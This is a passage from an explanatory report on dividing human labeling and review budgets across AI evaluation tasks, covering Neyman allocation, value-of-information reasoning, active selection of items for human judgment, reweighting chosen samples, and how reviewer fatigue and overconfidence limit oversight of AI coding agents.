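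More labels don't always help. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies labels that estimate what would have happened under a different choice and can be biased. In some cases, only a large enough batch improves on having no labels. In others, there is a best number of labels, and spending the whole budget in one place makes the result worse.

### Dividing labels between measurements

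The medical pilot helps the developer choose between two options. But often the developer wants to measure something on every task, such as the failure rate, and use the results for many later decisions. The developer then needs a rule for dividing the labels among the tasks.

Let W_i be the error weight of task i, meaning how much an error of a given size in its estimate matters, in dollars. Let S_i be the spread (standard deviation) of the labels, c_i the price of a label and n_i the number of labels. The variance of the estimate is S_i² / n_i, so the developer wants to minimise

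Σ W_i² S_i² / n_i

while keeping the total of c_i × n_i within its budget. One more label on task i reduces this sum by about W_i² S_i² / n_i². Dividing by the price gives the reduction per dollar:

W_i² S_i² / (c_i n_i²)

If this is higher on one task than on another, the developer can do better by moving a dollar to the first task. It should keep doing so until the amounts are equal, which happens when

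n_i is proportional to W_i × S_i / √c_i

This is a version of Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) applies it to human checks of AI predictions. The paper applies the weight to the squared error, so the weight appears under the square root in its formula, but the rule is the same.

Suppose an error of a given size matters 20 times as much on the medical task as on the support task, in proportion to the $400,000 and $20,000 at stake. A medical label costs 25 times as much as a support label. If labels vary equally on both tasks, the medical task should get 20 / √25 = 4 labels for each support label. With $20,200, the developer would buy 200 medical labels and 50 support labels.

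The answer depends on what the weights describe. If the developer wants to estimate the monthly cost of false passes, one percentage point represents $2 million for medical replies (1,000 at $2,000 each) and $10,000 for support replies (5,000 at $2 each), a ratio of 200. Medical false passes are rarer in the error-cost table, so their spread is about a third as large as that for support, and the rule gives about 13 medical labels for each support label.

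When the developer uses a judge to correct its estimates, S_i should be the spread that remains after the correction. The judge reduces the number of labels needed by two-thirds for support and medical answers, but by only about a third for code. The ratio of code labels to support or medical labels should therefore be about 40% higher than in a division that ignores the judge.

### The common price of an hour

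The same reasoning works for reviewers' time, even if it has different uses on different tasks. Suppose the invented developer has 60 hours of review time a week, and an hour costs the same on every task. It estimates what each additional ten hours would save:

| | Medical | Code | New language | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten hours | $9,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $800 |
| Second ten hours | $6,000 | $2,500 | $1,200 | $300 |
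| Third ten hours | $4,000 | $1,500 | $500 | $100 |
| Fourth ten hours | $2,000 | $800 | $200 | $50 |

Of the six most valuable blocks, three are for medical answers, two for code and one for the new language. Together they save $29,500. The least valuable block in the plan saves $250 an hour, and the best one left out would save $200 an hour.

The developer can reach this plan by setting a common price between those two figures, such as $225 an hour, and letting each team take every block worth more than that. The price is too low if the teams ask for more than 60 hours, and too high if some hours go unused. It also indicates whether the budget is too small, since ten more hours are worth buying if they cost less than $2,000.

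If an hour costs w_i on task i, and V_i(h_i) is the total saved by h_i hours there, the general condition is

V_i′(h_i) = λ × w_i

The left side is the value of one more hour, and λ, which is the same for every task, is the value of one more dollar of budget.

A fixed minimum for task i adds the constraint h_i ≥ m_i. An hour on a task held at its minimum may be worth less than the common price. If the developer guarantees support ten hours, it replaces a block of code review worth $2,500 with a block of support review worth $800, so the guarantee costs $1,700 a week. The developer can then decide whether the protection is worth that much.

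A limit on acceptable losses can determine how large a minimum has to be. Srivastava treats such a limit as a separate test, and no amount of expected benefit can make up for failing it. In one hypothetical example, an AI system issues 1,644 refunds a day, 1% of them unsafe, and each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200. Without review, the company would lose about $1.2 million a year, four times its $300,000 limit, so it has to stop 75% of unsafe refunds. Reviewers who catch 85% of the unsafe refunds they see would need to check 1,451 refunds a day. If the company can check only 600 a day, it should issue no more than about 920.

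The common price works well only if each extra block is worth less than the one before. That isn't true at the start of the medical pilot, where the first label alone is worth nothing but the first 50 together are worth $21,200. The developer should treat those 50 labels as a single block.

### Paying only for evidence that could change the plan

In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study a company that must choose a language model for each kind of work within a fixed budget. The company knows what each model costs but not how well each model does each kind of work. Its records can be misleading because some models received easier requests and because an automatic score may not measure what the company cares about.

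Their method doesn't try to measure everything. It has four steps:

1. Find the best plan using the current quality estimates.
2. Lower the estimate for every model in that plan as far as the evidence allows, raise all the others as far as it allows, and find the best plan again.
3. If the original plan is still the best, stop buying evidence.
4. Otherwise, buy evidence about a close rival to the current plan, update the estimates and repeat.

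Suppose one model scores 83% on support replies and another 80%. If the scores can overstate quality by up to 2 points, the first model is at least as good even in the worst case. If they can overstate it by up to 13 points, the first model's true quality could be 70% and the second's 80%, so we can't tell which is better. An error that raises every model's score on a task equally doesn't change which model scores highest.

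On a public collection of model scores, using the method to gather evidence on 35% of model-task pairs recovered 32% of the quality lost by trusting the company's records. Unlimited evidence of the same kind would have recovered only slightly more.

The method rarely reached a point where it could stop, though. On a video service's data, Khosravi and Huo used clicks as the automatic score and likes as the outcome the company cared about, and the typical error was about 13 points. With that much error, the evidence settled only 1 of the 210 planning problems they tried. Buying more scores wouldn't have helped, because they would have contained the same error. Most of the experiments replayed old results, and the researchers had to assume how large the scoring error could be wherever they couldn't measure it.

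The invented developer should buy fresh human labels only when the judge is the source of doubt and the labels might change the plan. Medical answers will probably stay first in its error-cost table, so if it can put people on two tasks, it should spend its evidence budget on choosing the second.

### Are the probabilities invented?

The most common objection to these calculations is that their precise results hide guesses, such as the 20% chance that the judge is unreliable. The developer can respond by checking how wrong a guess would have to be to change its decision. The medical pilot is worth more than its price if the chance of an unreliable judge is between about 5% and 44%. With that chance fixed at 20%, the pilot is worthwhile for any loss between about $128,000 and $1.35 million. The developer should rely on the judge if the loss is below that range and go straight to human judgments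 if it is above.

Iskandar recommends calculating the value of information under every set of assumptions that the existing evidence allows. The developer should buy new evidence if its value is always above the price, and shouldn't if its value is always below. If the value is above the price under some assumptions and below it under others, the conclusion depends on assumptions that the developer hasn't established.

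If the chance of an unreliable judge is between 10% and 30%, and the loss is between $200,000 and $800,000, the expected result of buying the medical pilot ranges from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $26,000. The pilot isn't certain to be worthwhile, but the developer risks very little by buying it. The developer also shouldn't check only the extreme assumptions. In Iskandar's example, the value of perfect information was at most £349 at the extremes, but £514 under a mixture of those assumptions.

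The support decision doesn't depend on the guessed probability, since relying on the judge costs less than paying people even if the judge is certain to be unreliable. The objection is stronger for a new kind of task, where the developer may have no good reason to guess 1% rather than 50%. In that case, the developer can start with a small random sample and do the calculation afterwards. Dividing the money equally would also rely on a guess, namely that another dollar is about equally useful on every task.

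### Labels that help several tasks

The calculations so far treat each task separately, which undervalues labels that help more than one. Suppose a new-language pilot costs $1,000. It would save $600 on new-language replies and, by revealing mistakes the judge makes in English, $700 on ordinary support. The developer should buy the pilot because it would save $1,300 in total, even though neither saving alone would cover the cost.

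Khosravi and Huo use this kind of sharing to correct a model's scores. They estimate from the fresh human judgments of the model how much the company's records overstate its performance, then adjust its score on all the other tasks. This works well if the records overstate performance by a similar amount on every task, but the corrected scores can be misleading if the amount varies.

A label can also be used twice on the same task. If the 100 medical pilot replies are among the 500 in the release test, the developer needs only 400 more human labels after a warning, which saves $10,000. Warnings occur 26% of the time, so this adds $2,600 to the pilot's value.

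The developer shouldn't add up the values of its pilots separately, though. If a medical pilot and a support pilot would both show that the judge overlooks missing warnings, the second adds little after the first. The simplest solution is to list the tasks that share a judge or reward model and value each plausible combination of pilots together. Four tasks have at most 15 combinations, but 73 kinds of work have far too many to check.

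Evidence kept from earlier decisions can also help or mislead. In simulations from *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), keeping old evidence raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 while conditions stayed the same. When the best way of working changed, the old evidence made the teams slower to adapt. Wang also found that paying for evidence can improve decisions but cost more than the better decisions save.

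### Failures nobody has thought of

The calculation gives no value to finding a problem that isn't on the developer's list. If nobody has imagined that the support model might invent discount codes, nobody assigns that failure a probability or a cost. Trying a range of probabilities doesn't help, because the developer can do that only for failures already on the list.

It is best to keep the small random audit of every task outside the value calculation. If reviewers label 100 random outputs from a task, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of its outputs, though they must also recognise it. Much rarer faults need other safeguards.

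### Comparison with simpler rules

A developer could avoid most of this work by buying the same number of labels for each task. The $20,200 budget for medical and support labels would buy about 194 of each, and by the earlier formula, the weighted variance would be only 2% higher than with the best division. Spending the same amount on each task is much worse, because it buys 101 medical labels and 2,525 support labels and nearly doubles the variance.

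Ye and colleagues compared giving every task the same number of labels with a method that learns each task's difficulty as labels arrive. They used 68 survey questions on which an AI had predicted people's answers. Equal division gave smaller errors when the budget was below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. With 2,000 labels or more, the learning method needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels for the same error. When the researchers made the questions differ widely in importance, cost and difficulty simultaneously, the learning method's error was up to 40% lower than that of equal division.

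*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds a modest gain. It calculates that varying the share of human review can save up to 12.9% of human labels when a judge predicts people's ratings well on one group of items and poorly on another. In a test in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a company had to identify the better of two service systems. Auditing at a fixed rate of about 33% took 93 steps on average, while the more complex Neyman allocation took 97 steps and audited about 40% of cases.

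The formulas do worst early on, when the developer has few labels from which to estimate each task's spread. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that a few unusual results can make a task seem more variable than it is, so that it gets too many labels. Ye and colleagues found the opposite problem on yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers are nearly all the same, the spread looks small, and the method stops collecting labels while its estimate is still poor.

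This is a serious danger for the hypothetical developer's medical task. Its judge missed no faults in the pilot, so the estimated spread of its misses is zero, and the formula would assign no more labels to finding misses. The developer should instead use a miss rate of 1%, the upper limit from its 300 labels.

*Position* (2025) proposes a sensible compromise in which the developer gives every question the same small number of samples, estimates the spread, and divides the rest of the budget by Neyman allocation. The developer has to count the initial labels as part of the budget, as *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) does when it compares methods, or the formula will seem to save more than it does.

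Ranking tasks by risk is quick and would correctly put the developer's medical task first, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on each task. If the developer spends its whole budget on the top task, it learns nothing about the others. The riskiest task also may not be the best place for a pilot. For example, if an unreliable medical judge could cost $2 million instead of $400,000, the developer should skip the pilot and have people label all 500 replies.

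## Choosing which items people should judge

After dividing its labeling budget among tasks, the developer still has to decide which items people should label within each task. If a reward model already predicts most comparisons correctly, most labels on randomly chosen items will only confirm its predictions, so the developer might learn more by selecting items deliberately. There are different methods for estimating which labels will be useful.

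### Five comparisons, four ways to choose

Suppose the hypothetical developer is training a reward model on pairs of medical answers, A and B. Its AI judge has labelled every pair and preferred A in all five pairs below. The developer trains three copies of the reward model from different random starting points. The table shows how many points higher each copy scores A than B. A negative number means B scored higher. The last column gives the range that probably contains A's true lead.

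| Question | Lead of A in the three copies | Average lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever tablets (two almost identical answers) | 0.3, 0.0, −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Switching antidepressants | 2.4, −1.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.8 to 2.6 |
| A rare drug in pregnancy | 7.1, 4.0, 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| A child's paracetamol dose | −1.6, −2.3, −3.0 | −2.3 | −3.1 to −1.5 |
| Ibuprofen with a blood-pressure medicine | 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.6 |

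The simplest method picks the comparison where the reward model's prediction is least confident. Here that is the hay fever comparison, where the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. But the two answers are almost identical, so a person's choice between them would be close to a coin toss, and the reward model would learn very little from it.

A second method picks the comparison that the copies dispute most. For antidepressants, the three copies put the chance that people prefer A at 92%, 18% and 57%. They can't all be right, so a label will correct at least one of them. A common way to measure this is

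information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each copy's prediction)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The average prediction is close to 50–50 on both questions, so the first term is about 1 bit for each. On hay fever, each copy is also unsure by itself, and the gain is only 0.01 bits. On antidepressants, the copies are surer of their conflicting predictions, and the gain is 0.30 bits.

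Optimal design, a branch of statistics about planning experiments, looks for the labels that would pin down the reward model most precisely. One version picks the comparison with the widest range, which is the pregnancy question. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. The whole pregnancy range is above zero, so the developer can already be confident that people prefer A. They would pick the comparison with the highest value of

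half the width of the range − size of the average lead

This gives 1.8 for antidepressants, 0.3 for hay fever and −0.5 for pregnancy.

The difference can be large in theory. If there are d unrelated comparisons and one is nearly tied, with a true lead of ε, choosing by width takes roughly d/ε² labels to get every winner right, while Zhao and Jun's rule takes roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a lead of 0.1, those come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, half of the 200 labels would go to finding out which of two almost equally good answers is better, and few developers would want to pay for that.

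The fourth method is to look for labels that the AI judge probably got wrong. On the paracetamol question, the judge chose A, but the reward model gives only a 9% chance that people would choose it. Either the judge or the reward model is wrong, and a pharmacist can tell which.

No method picks the ibuprofen question, because the judge and all three copies agree on answer A and the range is narrow. Yet a pharmacist would choose B, since A is clear and friendly but lacks a kidney warning.

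### Finding the AI's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a system from Microsoft that looks for cases like the paracetamol question. It works in rounds:

1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then ranks the comparisons by how far the reward model puts the AI's preferred answer ahead. At the bottom are those where the reward model favours the other answer.
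3. The developer reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, and has people judge the next ones up.
4. It trains a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels near the top of the ranking. It leaves out the doubtful AI labels in between.
5. It ranks everything again with the new reward model and repeats the process.

To reduce the number of human labels further, the researchers did this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On 93,000 comparisons of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. For the same number of human labels, accuracy improved 15.9 times as much as with randomly chosen labels on the first dataset and 5.3 times as much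 on the second.

They then trained language models on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each one with a model that had no preference training. On chatbot replies, the model trained with RLTHF won 58.1% of these comparisons. The model trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%, and the one trained with randomly chosen human labels won 52.5%.

These results probably overstate how much choosing helps. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels on chatbot replies and 20% on summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the truth and drew all the "human" labels in the experiment from them. The original labels do contain many mistakes, and a model trained on the reversed labels did better. But the simulated reviewers hardly ever disagreed with what a reward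 model could learn, and real pharmacists would.

The comparison with random choice also seems uneven. As the researchers describe it, they mixed the randomly chosen human labels in with the AI labels, whereas RLTHF counted each of its human labels four times and left out the doubtful AI labels. When the researchers removed those two steps from RLTHF in a test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on chatbot replies rose from 75.0% to only 75.8% after five rounds, instead of to 87.7%, so choosing the right comparisons achieved almost nothing by itself in that test. A developer that tries this method should give its randomly chosen labels the same treatment before concluding that the choice of items made the difference.

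The researchers suggest collecting labels in about two rounds. Spreading the labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but very small batches showed no clear benefit.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, use a second language model to find likely mistakes, so they don't need to train a reward model. GPT-4o labels each item, then the second model reads the item and its label and estimates the chance that the label is wrong. People review the items with the highest estimates until the budget runs out.

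The checker usually did best when it was a different model from the one that made the labels, which fits the earlier evidence that judges favour models resembling themselves. Asking the checker to reason step by step helped more consistently than asking the labeller to do so. The researchers suggest testing several models on a small human-labelled set, then using the best as the labeller and the second best as the checker.

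They tested the method by training small classifiers on the finished labels. They had people review a share of items equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which is just enough to fix every mistake if the checker finds them all.

| Task | Share people reviewed | Accuracy, AI labels only | Accuracy, with review | Accuracy, human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in photos | 11.5% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
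| Types of clothing | 21.8% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

Review recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on every task and nearly all of it on some, but on medical scans people still had to review almost a third of the items. The results table has no row for reviewing the same number of items at random, which is the comparison a developer most needs. Random review would probably have done worse, because reviewing 10% of labels at random fixes only about 10% of the mistakes.

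### Three sources and a limit on errors

A developer can also choose among several sources for each item's label. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person, and selects among them based on the fast model's uncertainty about its own answer. The developer keeps the fast model's label if the uncertainty is below a first threshold, uses the reasoning model's label if it is between the first and second thresholds, and asks a person if it is above the second. This extends Chow's rule for referring doubtful items, but the developer sets the thresholds from labelled data and doesn't have to trust the model's stated probabilities.

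To set the thresholds, the developer collects human labels on a calibration set and tries many pairs of thresholds on it. For each pair, it measures how often the final labels would have been wrong and calculates

upper bound = measured error rate + 1.645 × s / √m

where m is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the calibration set has 500 items and the developer will accept 5% errors. A cautious pair of thresholds gets 3% wrong, so its upper bound is 4.3% and it passes. A looser pair gets 4% wrong, but its upper bound is 5.4%, so the developer rejects it. Among the pairs that pass, the developer uses the cheapest. There is then about a 95% chance that the true error rate is within the limit, as long as new items resemble the calibration set.

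On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the method cut costs by 78.5% with an average error of 4.0%. With only the fast model and people, it cut costs by 70.9%, so adding the reasoning model helped moderately. The savings on four other benchmarks ranged from 46% to 86%.

Zeng and colleagues based the 78.5% on the amount of text a model generates, not on dollars. They counted each human label as 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), the longest answer a model could give. If a pharmacist's judgment costs $22 and a model's answer costs a few cents, the saving in dollars is roughly the share of items that no pharmacist sees. The 78.5% also leaves out the labels in the calibration set, about 90% of which came from people. Their cost would be trivial for a job of 100,000 items but could cancel the saving on a job of 1,000.

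Like raw agreement, a limit on the average error rate can hide rare faults, because a system that passed every medical reply would meet the 5% limit. The method accepts other measures of loss, so the developer could limit the average cost in dollars instead. But a few very expensive errors make s large, which raises the upper bound. One $2,000 false pass in 500 replies averages $4 a reply, but the upper bound is about $10.60.

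### When random choice does as well

The evidence against choosing items is about as strong as the evidence for it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They began with 30 human labels and added 50 at a time until they had 530. They compared random choice with four selection methods, two that select comments the classifier is uncertain about and two that select for variety.

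The average performance of all four methods over the whole process was within 0.04 of random choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two methods based on variety sometimes did worse than random. The least-confident method did best in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and label source, but by small amounts. The researchers also trained classifiers on labels from GPT-5.2. The table gives the four classifiers' final F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms.

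| Training labels | Price | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, chosen at random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, least confident | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

The GPT-5.2 labels clearly outperformed the 530 chosen human labels on three classifiers and performed about the same on the fourth. They also outperformed 3,800 human labels on three of the four. The human labels cost only about 8 cents each, so the price gap would be much larger if experts did the labeling.

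How the researchers worded the question mattered more than which comments people labelled. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, its labels matched people's 77% of the time. Asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively, raised that to 84%. With 3,800 labels, the two-part question improved the classifiers by 0.018 to 0.050, while choosing the lowest-confidence comments for people to label improved them by 0.002 to 0.026.

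Despite the study's result, choosing which comments people judge can still help when relevant ones are rare. A language model had already reduced 278,000 comments to about 26,000 on immigration, so even a random sample was relevant. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the result might not apply to an unfiltered collection. If only one comment in 200 had been relevant, a random sample of 530 would have contained two or three relevant comments, and almost any sensible method of choosing would have helped.

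The researchers cite earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Lowell and colleagues, that found unreliable gains limit the use of active learning in practice. Later studies they cite often find that active learning on text does no better than choosing items at random, frequently because of what the collection contains.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active learning on reward models. They used information gain to choose 60 comparisons from 150,000, and tried five ways of estimating the reward model's uncertainty. In each comparison, a labeller judged two short clips of a simulated robot or a moving object.

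Three of the five methods beat random choice by a statistically significant margin with simulated labels, but none did with labels from real people. The researchers suspect this is because the people in the crowd wanted different things, while the methods look for a single set of preferences. The result may not hold for a language model's reward model, since the study used small reward models, only 60 labels, and tasks that involved movement instead of language.

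It does fit a pattern in the evidence, though. Choosing items has done worst where real people disagree about the label. RLTHF did well with reviewers whose labels the researchers had made more predictable, and HyPAC did well on maths, logic, code and multiple-choice questions, which have right answers.

### Confident mistakes

A method that sends people the items a model is uncertain about misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, as in the ibuprofen comparison. OpenAI's search for upset users has a similar gap. Training on AI labels seems to make confident mistakes more common. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were over 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their mistakes. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. A developer that sent people only predictions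 below 90% confidence could therefore miss more than a third of the mistakes.

Using a second model to check the labels doesn't help if both models make the same mistake. Hakimi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, each with two sets of settings. All four versions labelled most comments about border control as hostile to immigrants, at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did. Many of those comments were criticising politicians. The topic made up only about 1% of the test set, so the errors barely affected the overall scores, but people who write about border control would have noticed them.

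As a safeguard, RLTHF has people check less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the top of the ranking, where the reward model agrees most with the AI's labels. In a quarter of the chatbot dataset, that is at most about 40 comparisons. Even if people find no mistakes in 40 random comparisons, the true error rate could be as high as 7.5%. The check would catch an AI judge that had misunderstood the whole task, but it would probably miss one that overlooks kidney warnings.

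### Difficult items and matters of taste

Items that are difficult for a model are often difficult for people too. In the TikTok study, pairs of people agreed on 56% to 69% of comments on the most contested topics and over 90% of those on the clearest. Classifiers kept getting one sarcastic comment wrong. Readers couldn't tell whether it was mocking people who accept immigrants or people who want immigrants to adopt German culture, so another label wouldn't have settled its meaning.

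Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They say that mistaken human labels get mixed up with the difficult comparisons that RLTHF sends to people, so the mistakes can carry over into later rounds. This is partly why they corrected the labels before the experiment.

Suppose a pharmacist judges 95% of typical comparisons correctly but only 65% of the ones the developer chooses. If three pharmacists judge each chosen comparison and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct about 72% of the time. The developer pays three times as much per comparison, and the labels are still much less accurate than one pharmacist's labels on typical comparisons.

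Information gain is meant to avoid comparisons that human judgments can't settle, since it gives a comparison a low score when every copy of the reward model predicts a near tie. But this works only if the copies have learned that people disagree about such comparisons. If they were trained on few similar ones, their predictions may differ as much on a matter of taste as on a matter of fact.

The developer can check for this cheaply by having two pharmacists independently judge both the first 50 chosen comparisons and 50 random ones. If they agree much less often on the chosen ones, the developer should read some of the disagreements before buying more judgments. The pharmacists may need clearer instructions or more information about the patient, and in some cases both answers may be fine.

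### Measuring with a chosen sample

Labels on chosen items give a false picture of how often a model fails. Suppose the invented developer's judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 medical replies as suspicious. Unknown to the developer, 120 of the suspicious replies and 80 of the other 9,000 are faulty, so the true failure rate is 2%. Each suspicious reply has a 50% chance of going to a pharmacist, and each of the others has a 5% chance. On average, the result is:

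| | Suspicious replies | Other replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 5% | |
| Replies reviewed | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| Faults found | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Faults after reweighting | 60 / 0.5 = 120 | 4 / 0.05 = 80 | 200 |

The pharmacists find faults in 64 of the 950 replies they read, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. To correct this, the developer divides each fault by the chance that its reply had of being reviewed:

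estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × sum of (1 / π_i) over the faults found

Here N is the number of replies and π_i is the chance that reply i would go to a pharmacist. Each fault found among the suspicious replies counts as 2, because the pharmacists saw about half of them, and each fault found among the others counts as 20. The total is 200 faults in 10,000 replies, or 2%.

Reweighting makes the estimate right on average, but not necessarily precise. Its standard error here is about 0.40 percentage points, compared with about 0.43 for a random sample of 950 replies, so choosing which replies to review hardly improves the estimate of the failure rate. It does help the pharmacists find 64 faulty replies instead of about 19, which gives the developer far more examples to learn from. If precision mattered most, the developer could follow the Neyman rule and move nearly half of the reviews of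 suspicious replies to the other replies, which would lower the standard error to about 0.35.

Very small chances of review make the estimate unstable. Suppose the developer gives each of the other replies only a 0.1% chance of review. The pharmacists read about nine of them and usually find no faults, so the estimate is around 1.2%. About 8% of the time they find at least one fault. Each fault counts as 1,000, so even one raises the estimate to around 11%. If the developer never reviews the other replies at all, no weighting can account for the 80 faults among them.

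The same thing can ruin a model in training. Lin and colleagues adapt the method of correcting an AI judge's average to the loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit its training labels:

loss = average of [loss on AI label + (loss on human label − loss on AI label) × δ / π]

Here δ is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 otherwise, and π is again the chance of review. One version sets π in proportion to the checker's estimate that the label was wrong. On the car photos, many of these chances were tiny, so a few human labels had very large weights. The classifier's accuracy fell to 11.5%, from 83.7% with AI labels alone.

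They recommend reviewing every item above a threshold, which produced the results with review in the earlier table. Every reviewed item then has a weight of 1, so no single label can dominate. But the AI's mistakes below the threshold stay in the data. If there are few of these mistakes, the data still works well enough for training, but the developer can't estimate their number from the reviewed items.

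Dividing by the chance of review only works if the developer knows that chance. The developer should record π for every item when choosing which ones people will judge, because it may not be able to reconstruct π after the judge or the reward model changes. In the version of their method with a proven guarantee, Zhao and Jun also have people judge all the chosen comparisons a second time, because the formula for their ranges assumes that earlier answers didn't affect which comparisons people saw.

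### When choosing beats a random sample

Choosing items makes most sense when the developer wants to find or fix mistakes, and those mistakes are rare but concentrated in items it can recognise. In the medical example, 12% of the suspicious replies are faulty, compared with 2% overall. At $22 a review, finding one faulty reply costs about $1,100 with random review and $183 when reviewing only suspicious replies. If each suspicious reply is hard enough to need three pharmacists, the cost rises to $550, still half that of random review. If only 5% of the suspicious replies were faulty, using three pharmacists would cost $1,320 per faulty reply found, and random review would be cheaper.

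The developer can estimate these rates from its random pilot sample. It ranks the pilot replies by suspicion and counts how many faults are near the top. With only six faults in its medical pilot, the estimate would be rough, but if none of the six were in the most suspicious third, the developer shouldn't trust the ranking.

People also have to be able to determine the right judgment for the chosen items. They are more likely to manage this for code, where a programmer can show that a security flaw exists, than for the tone of a support reply. On the new-language task, the first reviewers hardly agreed, so choosing the most difficult replies would have made their labels even less reliable. The developer should sample replies at random for this task until its new reviewers agree on typical ones.

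For training labels, the developer should first ask whether a large number of AI labels would be good enough and cheaper. On the support task they probably would be, since the judge did well in the pilot and its mistakes do little harm. On the medical task they would be a poor substitute if the judge keeps overlooking kidney warnings, because 25,000 labels that overlook those warnings would teach the reward model to ignore the warnings too.

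If choosing still seems worthwhile, the developer can test it before committing the whole budget. It can buy labels for equal numbers of chosen and random items, train a reward model on each set in the same way, and compare the two models on a separate random sample. The test needs to be fairly large, because if the two models disagree on 15% of 400 test comparisons, a gap in accuracy of less than about 4 points could be chance. A gain as small as those in the TikTok study might not show up. If the gain is that small, it is better to buy random labels, because the developer can also use them to measure how often its model fails.

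## Reviewers' workload, audits and changes of plan

Reviewers get tired, hurry when the queue is long, and check a system less after it has been right many times. In its plan, the developer gives each task a number of review hours and treats every hour as equally good. If it measured its reviewers' accuracy when they were fresh, it will overestimate how accurate they are in later hours.

### How judgment changes with load

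Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced programmers who supervise AI coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent work and checked the finished code instead. They found this difficult because they had only a shallow understanding of code they hadn't written. Whenever an agent corrected a mistake, they also felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

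Many reviewers took shortcuts to keep up. Some assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ elsewhere. But these reviewers used agents heavily and knew the agents' weaknesses, so less experienced reviewers would probably do worse.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload when they read code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. This is probably because they still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's account with their own understanding. A developer that gives its reviewers AI summaries shouldn't assume that they will need less time per item.

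In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how often people miss mistakes in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a developer can't rely on reviewers to know when they have missed something.

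Participants went beyond the required code checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but found evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 of those cases. In five of the 35, the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so chance may explain part of the difference. The result does fit an interview in which one regular AI user said they checked the AI's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. If 4% of the replies a pharmacist reads are faulty, there will be about 24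 good replies between one fault and the next, which gives the pharmacist plenty of time to stop looking closely.

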